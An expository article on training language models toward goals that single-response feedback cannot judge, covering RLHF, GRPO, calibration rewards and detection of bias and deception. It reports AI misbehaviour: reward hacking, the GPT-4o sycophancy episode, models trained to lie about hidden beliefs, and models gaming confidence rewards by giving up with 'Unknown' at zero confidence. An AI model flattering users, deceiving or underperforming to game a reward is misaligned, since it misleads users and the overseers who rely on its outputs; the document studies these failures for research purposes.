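# Training AI systems toward goals that cannot be judged from a single response

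## How feedback on single responses trains a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. They then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to answer questions and behave as they want. Post-training usually relies on judgments of single responses, such as a person preferring one response to another or a program confirming that the answer to a sum is right. But some goals can't be judged from one response. For example, a single "I'm 80% sure" doesn't show whether the model's 80% claims come true 80% of the time. For such goals, researchers have tried to get a training signal from statistics over many responses, from the model's internal activity, and from what happens to people after a conversation.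 Most of these attempts keep ordinary post-training methods but change the source of the reward.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and changes to get higher rewards. The system's rule for acting is its policy. A language model is itself a policy, written $\pi$, which gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$.

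Engineers traditionally write the reward function by hand, which works for a game score but works badly for a goal like "a helpful answer". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of what goes wrong, such as agents that quit a game early because quitting avoids a penalty. This is called reward hacking, where a system earns the reward without doing what the designer meant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written function with one that a second model learns from people's judgments.

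### From a comparison to a score

The standard method dates from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training ChatGPT later followed. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels, with the reward model scoring the responses.

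Feedback usually takes the form of comparisons because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks a preference, sometimes on a scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, then kept only which response won. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning response need not be correct. Both may be wrong, and the model still learns from which one the annotator preferred.

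To turn wins and losses into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

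If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31, with a larger correction, if it scores it one point below.

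Bradley-Terry assumes that each choice is a noisy measurement of a real underlying strength. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sometimes no such strength exists. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one annotator saw the same trivial exchange three times (a "Hello" and an offer of help) and scored it 10, 50 and 100. That case is extreme, but in about a fifth of PRISM's near-identical pairs, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. These inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and dropping the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that people probably do hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and they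 leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model. They worry most about value-laden judgments, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

### Raising the expected reward

With a reward model in hand, the developers let the policy write responses to many prompts, score each one, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushed too far, this goes wrong in a predictable way. The score keeps climbing while the quality people care about levels off and then falls, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy finds the places where it errs. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that help nobody, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score through some quirk of the reward model. The usual defense is a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.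 The full objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over those responses. A response that has become ten times as likely as at the start contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its penalty is about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is largest for text that the starting model would almost never have written, which is where a reward model trained on ordinary text is least reliable. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy safe but nearly unchanged. Lowering it allows more improvement, but also more exploitation of the reward model's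 errors.

There are several algorithms for carrying out this maximization. InstructGPT used one called PPO, which needs yet another learned network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets rid of that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each, and computes for response $i$ an advantage

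$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one response in a group of four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Its advantage is about 1.7, and theirs are about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the first response somewhat more likely and every token in the others somewhat less likely, with a cap on how much any single update counts. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many teams therefore discard problems that the model always or never solves, and a common rule is to keep those it solves 20 to 80% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation is contentious because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the responses did equally well or badly. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step.

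Some tasks don't need a learned reward, because a program can check the answer. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it puts its final answer in a marked box, and a few lines of code award 1 if the box holds 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first models to reason at length before answering, describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs. Checkable rewards are so much harder to exploit that many teams training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty.

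### The assumption behind all of it

Whether the reward comes from a learned model or a test suite, it is a function of one prompt and one response. GRPO compares responses within a group, but it also scores each one separately first. The objective then averages the scores without comparing answers to different prompts. The KL penalty depends on the policy's whole distribution of responses, but it only measures how far the policy has moved. All these methods therefore assume that someone can judge a response by reading it alone or alongside another. That is clearly true for arithmetic, but it is doubtful for three other goals that developers have, because the evidence an annotator would need may lie outside the text they are shown.

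A single response does not show whether a model is honest about its uncertainty. If a model says that a museum opens at ten on Sundays and adds that it is 90% sure, an annotator can check the opening time, but not whether the model is right nine times in ten when it claims that much confidence. Annotators also miss errors they could check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had models answer under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotation. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues could not establish causation, and the assertive answers may have been better in other ways. Still, a reward model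 trained on such ratings is likely to give higher scores to answers that sound sure.

Subtle prejudice is different because a single response may contain no error. Suppose a manager asks for a reference for Maria, and the model writes a warm letter calling her dependable and kind to colleagues. No reasonable annotator would object. The letter is a problem only if the model tends to emphasize brilliance and leadership when asked for the same letter about a Mark with the same record. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias. Annotators can see an insult in one response but not a slight bias that appears only across hundreds, which may explain the difference, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

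Manipulation is hard to judge from a single response. For example, a user may be unsure whether to cancel a gym membership, and the model may reply in a friendly tone with several reasons to keep it, all of them true. Whether this is advice or manipulation depends on what the model left out, what the user believed beforehand, and whether the user later regrets the choice. An annotator reading the reply knows little of this.

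### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback on single responses can also mislead a developer about a fairly obvious fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with whatever they said. In an example that Lambert repeats, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

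OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with many weighted reward signals, for correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and other qualities. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

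Before release, the model generally did well on offline evaluations, which run it on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, and it relied on the evaluation and A/B test results. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

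This account comes from OpenAI, which describes no comparison run without the thumbs signal, so we can only guess how much that signal was to blame. The case is also an imperfect example of a fault that can't be seen in a single response, because anyone can see what is wrong with the reply to the prophet. The trouble arose partly because the people rating the replies were the ones being flattered. The A/B test combined the reactions of many such people with some data on how they used the product, but a large part of what it measured was still whether a reply pleased someone who had just read it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight instead to users' long-term satisfaction, which no one can measure when a response appears.

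## Why one response can lack the evidence needed to judge it

A single response can lack the evidence needed to judge it for three reasons. Calibration and equal treatment depend on how often a model says things, so they are properties of many responses taken together. Honesty depends on how a model's words relate to what it internally represents as true, which is hidden from the reader. Manipulation is an effect on a person, and detecting it requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened.

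One sentence can raise several of these problems at once. A model that says "I'm 70% sure" may be right only half the time when it claims that confidence, and it may also be misreporting its own internal estimate. Distinguishing the problems is still useful because they have different remedies. Another thousand responses would help expose a biased hiring assistant, but would help much less in determining whether one particular statement was a lie.

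### Properties of many responses

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, distinguished "pointwise" conditions, which every text must meet, from "distributional" ones, which only a collection can meet. In their example, a developer wants every text to be about sports and half of the texts to mention a female character. A reader can check whether a single text is about sports, but can't tell from it whether the second condition is met, because texts with and without a female character are both allowed.

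The same thing happens when a model imitates a biased coin. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of about 68%. But "heads" is a permissible answer on every flip, so an annotator would have no grounds to mark any single flip down.

Calibration, like the fairness of a coin, is hard to judge from one result. Suppose a model gives an answer at 70% confidence and the answer is wrong. The error doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated model gets 30% of such answers wrong. If the alternative is an overconfident model whose 70% claims are right 60% of the time, a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 under overconfidence and 0.3 under calibration. Someone who started with even odds should now think overconfidence only 57% likely.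 Ten answers at 70% confidence aren't much better, because a calibrated model will get six or fewer of them right about 35% of the time.

To find out how many answers would be enough, we can use the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook. Say we accept a 5% chance of accusing a calibrated model (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of catching a model whose true rate is 60% (the power). These choices correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.842, and the number of cases is

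$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} + 0.842\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.7 - 0.6}\right)^2 \approx 172$$

A correction for the approximation behind the formula raises this to 182. Detecting smaller faults takes far more data because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 70% from 65%, for example, takes about 676 cases. All of these cases must be claims made at 70%, so the model's 50% and 90% claims need separate samples.

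Detecting overall calibration error also takes many samples. In simulations with realistic confidence scores, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that detecting an average error of 2% took over 10,000 samples, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be reliably detected. These figures depend on the error being similar at nearby confidence levels. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that if the error can vary arbitrarily sharply from one level to the next (for example, if confidence is too high at 70.1% but too low at 70.2%), some miscalibrated models cannot be reliably detected from any finite sample.

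Detecting prejudice also takes large samples. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports hiring biases in language models that changed acceptance rates by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Distinguishing a 50% acceptance rate from a 54% one takes about 2,450 applications in each group, according to the formula for comparing two proportions in *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample sizes for medical researchers. Matched pairs of applications can reduce that number, but a single application would still not be enough.

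### Why a fixed reward cannot insist on a mixture

An annotator can't see a distribution in a single response. For goals that require a mixture of responses, a short argument shows that no choice of scores for single responses can get around this problem and push the policy toward the right distribution.

Suppose Maria and Mark have the same record, and the model could write either of two good reference letters for each of them, one stressing brilliance and the other dependability. Policy $A$ always calls Mark brilliant and Maria dependable, and policy $B$ does the reverse. Policy $M$ mixes $A$ and $B$ by picking the letter with a coin toss, so each candidate gets the "brilliant" letter half the time.

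With a fixed reward $r(x,y)$ for each prompt and response, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

The policy's probabilities enter this expression only by being multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. In other words, $J$ is linear in them, and so the mix earns exactly the average of what its two ingredients earn:

$$J(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}J(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}J(B)$$

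Suppose $M$ is optimal. Then neither $J(A)$ nor $J(B)$ can be higher than $J(M)$. Since their average equals $J(M)$, both must equal $J(M)$, so both one-sided policies are also optimal. This holds for any scores, however well chosen.

A squared gap between the groups is nonlinear. Let $g$ be the probability of a "brilliant" letter for Mark minus the same probability for Maria. It is 1 under $A$, −1 under $B$ and 0 under $M$, so $g^2$ is 1, 1 and 0. The mix has a smaller squared gap than the average of $A$ and $B$, which is impossible for a linear quantity. The squaring is needed because the plain gap $g$ is linear, and a developer who minimized it would end up with $B$.

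A KL penalty changes the result. It isn't linear in the policy's probabilities, so it can make one mixture the unique optimum, though which mixture depends on the starting model. As Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poly-EPO*, a developer can always rewrite a group objective as a score for each response if the score may change with the policy. An annotator's verdict on a text is fixed, so it is not such a score.

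Fixed rewards can still produce equal treatment. A reward that punished every mention of brilliance would close the gap between Maria and Mark, but it would also withhold praise from people who have earned it. Stated confidence can also be scored one answer at a time. The best policy for a given question is then to state one number, with no mixing needed, and some scoring rules favor the honest number on average. However, no single score can show whether the model is calibrated.

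*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines ties between optimal policies under checkable rewards. Without a KL penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores the same as a model that spreads its probability over all the correct answers, so the reward neither discourages variety nor preserves it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves much the same thing.

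In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) prepared a model to write solutions to math problems in five languages about equally often, then rewarded it only for correct answers, whatever the language. The model lost much of that variety and came to write mostly in Chinese on grade-school problems and mostly in Spanish on competition problems. This isn't a pure demonstration of the tie, since the model may have been slightly better in some languages than in others, and the runs included a KL penalty, which evidently wasn't strong enough to keep the five languages in balance.

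### Statements and what the model represents as true

Honesty is hard to judge for a different reason. It depends on what the model internally represents as true, which a response may not show. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1934. The same sentence is a mistake if the model represents 1932 as the correct date and a lie if it represents 1934 as correct.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, separates honesty from accuracy by asking each question twice, once under pressure to deceive and once neutrally. It takes the neutral answer as the model's belief. The model is honest if its statement under pressure matches that belief, and accurate if the belief matches the facts. A true statement can therefore be dishonest, if the model believes it is false. "Belief" is a convenient word for something that researchers often can't identify,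 and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

There may also be no relevant belief to find. A model trained to call the sky green might still represent it as blue, might have come to represent it as green, or might just have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. It is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran into this problem when they examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide things. They found limited evidence that those models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that, in role-play, it isn't clear that a false statement should count as a knowing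 falsehood.

Cooney and colleagues then trained their own models, some of them to act on a secret belief that the user is female. One of these models chose the feminine verb form when a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. But when a user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. An annotator who saw only that reply would probably approve of it, since an honest model would give a similar one.

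Rewarding true answers wherever someone can check them does not guarantee that a model will be honest where no one can, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose engineers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and every label they provide is right. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to report what the engineers would say. Both policies earn full reward in training. They give different answers only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to find.

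The theorem shows that a training method may produce a model that imitates the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. This applies to any method that doesn't favor one model over another when both perform equally well in training. The theorem doesn't establish how often such imitation occurs, and its proof concerns idealized agents that adapt perfectly to every change in their circumstances. If the evaluator made mistakes in a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up imitating the evaluator.

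### Effects on a person

Suppose the user who was unsure about the gym membership reads the model's friendly reply and keeps paying. The reply may not have caused this, since many people keep gym memberships they have thought of canceling. To know what effect the reply had, we would need to compare what the user did with what the same user would have done that day without it, and we can observe only the first.

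Even together, the reply and the user's decision don't show what the user would have decided after a different reply. Researchers can estimate the average effect by giving different replies to randomly chosen groups. If 60% of users keep a membership after a friendly reply and 45% after a neutral one, the friendly reply raised the rate by about 15 points, but this average doesn't identify the people whose minds it changed. A changed mind also doesn't prove manipulation, because good advice changes minds too. Someone still has to judge whether the reply worked by informing people or by exploiting them, and whether it left them worse off.

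### Tasks that are only hard to judge

This differs from the ordinary problem of tasks too difficult for the annotator. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune as an example of a fact that was hidden at first and later observed. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position.

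For most hard judgments in AI training, someone with enough time, skill or equipment can reach a verdict on the particular response. A specialist or a set of tests can find a bug that a tired annotator missed. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed factual errors that the researchers caught by checking carefully. A long mathematical proof may take weeks to read, but whatever makes it valid or invalid is on the page.

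No instrument can measure from a single claim how often claims made with 70% confidence are true, because one claim doesn't have a rate. There may be a fact about whether a single response is a lie, and a better instrument could reveal it, but that instrument would have to examine the model rather than the text.

### Would a better judge help?

Better judges can solve part of this problem. An expert, or a strong AI model with plenty of context, might notice faults that crowdworkers can't. How much such judges help depends on which evidence is missing.

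Calibration is the clearest example of a goal that cannot be judged from a single response. A well-informed judge can criticize a single forecast, such as a model's claim that a fair coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. But that criticism is about whether the number fits the evidence, which is a separate question from calibration. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and of little use to anyone. A judge with a radar image could object to the forecast on most mornings and still learn nothing about the forecaster's calibration.

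The judge also cannot look up the true probability of rain tomorrow. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The weather records would look the same in both worlds, so we could not tell which one we live in, however much outcome data we had. *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes that we should judge a forecaster against what happened over many days, without assuming that true probabilities exist. This approach also settles disputes between forecasters. Roth and colleagues show that if two models disagree substantially on many cases, one can always find a large group of cases on which the average outcome will prove at least one of them wrong.

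A judge who sees the letters for Maria and Mark side by side has a much better chance of detecting prejudice than one who sees only Maria's. But a model's responses vary by chance, so the two letters would differ even if the names were the same. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) recommends comparing groups of responses for this reason. It also finds that tools for measuring sentiment miss subtle bias, because the biased responses are usually neutral or positive in tone.

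The judge could also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and sometimes this is enough. In the hiring, loan and admissions tests of *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the model Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics in its reasoning. The other models tended to leave such factors out, and the researchers found their biases by comparing acceptance rates. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was mostly below 0.6.

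*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests why the reasoning can look innocent. The study compared a model's reasoning about job candidates presented as Black women with its reasoning about candidates presented as White men. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among the sentences that most often led to a rejection. Across eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions, although the pattern was statistically significant for only five. Being overqualified is a normal reason to turn someone down, and a judge reading a single response can't see that such reasons came up more often for some candidates than for others.

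The skeptic has a much better case for honesty, provided that the extra context comes from the model itself. A careful judge who sees only the reply often has to abstain. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, instructs its AI judge not to treat every false statement as deceptive, and to answer "none" when the evidence fits an innocent explanation equally well.

Cooney and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, the model's reasoning as well as its reply. On the models they had trained to lie, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Three detectors that relied on internal activations or answer probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.65. However, the researchers had kept only lies where the model's reasoning clearly showed the contrary belief,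 which gave a judge that reads reasoning an advantage. Lies would be harder to detect if the model's reasoning didn't reveal them.

Manipulation is an intermediate case. A judge who knew the gym's terms, the user's finances and the whole conversation could spot a reply that invented a deadline or left out an easy way to cancel. Such a reply would be good evidence of an attempt to manipulate, which is a reason to give judges more context than they usually get. But it wouldn't show that the attempt worked. Even if the user later regrets keeping the membership, they may have kept it out of habit, and the judge can only guess what they would have done if the model had plainly listed the terms.

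## Rewarding honest statements of confidence

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, but developers who know which answers are right can train it by scoring each answer separately. The score must be highest, on average, when the model's stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. If the model learns to do this on every question, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence will be right, even though the reward never measures that frequency.

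### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

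Suppose a model answers 600 questions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and answers another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A low ECE doesn't make a model informative. The forecaster who says "30%" every morning has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, also takes account of how much the forecasts tell us. It is the average of $(q - z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $z$ is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

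$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(q - a_q)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_q - \bar a)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \bar a(1 - \bar a)$$

Here $a_q$ is the share of claims at confidence $q$ that came true, and $\bar a$ is the share of all claims that came true. The calibration part is zero if $a_q = q$ at every stated confidence. Resolution is high if the forecaster gives high confidence to claims that come true and low confidence to claims that don't. The last part depends only on how often claims come true overall.

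The 30% forecaster has perfect calibration and no resolution, so the Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A second forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says "90%" on a quarter of days and "10%" on the rest. This forecaster has a resolution of 0.12, so the Brier score is 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. Researchers often report a related measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence is uninformative scores 0.5.

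### Why a right/wrong reward ignores confidence

Suppose a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model states confidence $q$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $p$, whatever $q$ is. The model gets the same expected reward for saying "I'm certain" as for saying "I'm 70% sure", so this reward does not train it to state its confidence accurately.

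The effect is worse if we read confidence from the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. *SanSi* (2026) points out that the expected reward is then the probability on the right answer, and that the model maximizes it by putting all its probability on one answer, so this training pushes the model toward certainty.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right/wrong reward on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When asked for its confidence at test time, the model nearly always gave a number between 90% and 100%. It got 63% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50.

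### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' alternative is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer at 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one at 70% earns −0.49. At 100% confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

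$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only at $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting the true probability, which earns $p^2$ on average. At $p = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, as it does with the Brier score. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

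Each answer is either right or wrong, so the "true probability" $p$ means the chance of being right given what the model can infer. If a model can't distinguish a hundred questions by difficulty and gets 70 right, 70% is the best confidence it can give for each.

In the experiments, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For a third of the questions, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so that the model would see questions it had good reason to be unsure about.

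On ordinary HotpotQA questions, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. AUROC rose to 0.69. In a separate set of runs on mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from having the model analyze its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the conventionally trained model to do this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was still only 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

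RLCR worked less well on unfamiliar material. On six other datasets, the HotpotQA-trained model had an average ECE of 0.21, which is much better than the 0.46 from a right/wrong reward but still a large error. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Results also varied by model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

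A second model can supply the confidence instead. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the conventionally trained model's answers were right. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67). But it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar datasets and required running two large models. A probe on the answering model's activations did even worse.

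### How a confidence reward can favor wrong answers

RLCR needs the correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct loses $p(1-p)$ on average, which is zero if the answer is certain to be wrong. The model can therefore get a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and it produced empty or trivial answers at zero confidence. Its ECE was also zero, so a developer who checked only calibration would have thought the training had fully succeeded.

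Adding a bonus for correct answers doesn't fix every proper score. The logarithmic score gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. With a bonus of 1 for being right, an honest model expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. An honest answer earns more than 0 only when $p$ is above about 0.648. Under RLCR's reward, an honest answer at $p = 0.5$ earns 0.25, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

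Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. A proper score avoids it if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. RLCR's reward only just meets this condition, since both answers earn 0. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, and the model does better by giving up on any question where its chance of being right is below 50%. The logarithmic score also fails the condition, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

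Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy depended on the difficulty of the questions as follows:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score with bonus | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

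With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. We would expect this if it was giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some models trained on this kind of reward ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The theory shows when gaming increases the reward, but not whether a model will discover it. On a set of difficult math problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, while on an easier set the doubled penalty did almost no damage. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with the logarithmic reward gave up entirely on a guessing game where its confidence was usually low, but it kept an accuracy of 59.5% on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues also found a simple fix. When they shrank the logarithmic penalty enough that gaming increased the reward only if the chance of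 being right was below about 0.5%, accuracy stayed close to that of right/wrong training.

### From the right incentive to a calibrated model

A model earns the highest expected reward under a proper reward by stating its true confidence, but training may not produce a model that does so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about RLCR, which it describes as an incentive and not a guarantee.

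GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts in a group are split between 80% and 90%. Under the logarithmic score, 90% scores about 0.12 higher than 80% if the event happens and about 0.69 lower if it doesn't. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69, which is negative, so 80% is the better forecast. But all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, and dividing by the spread of their scores makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain comes four times as often, the model moves toward 90%.

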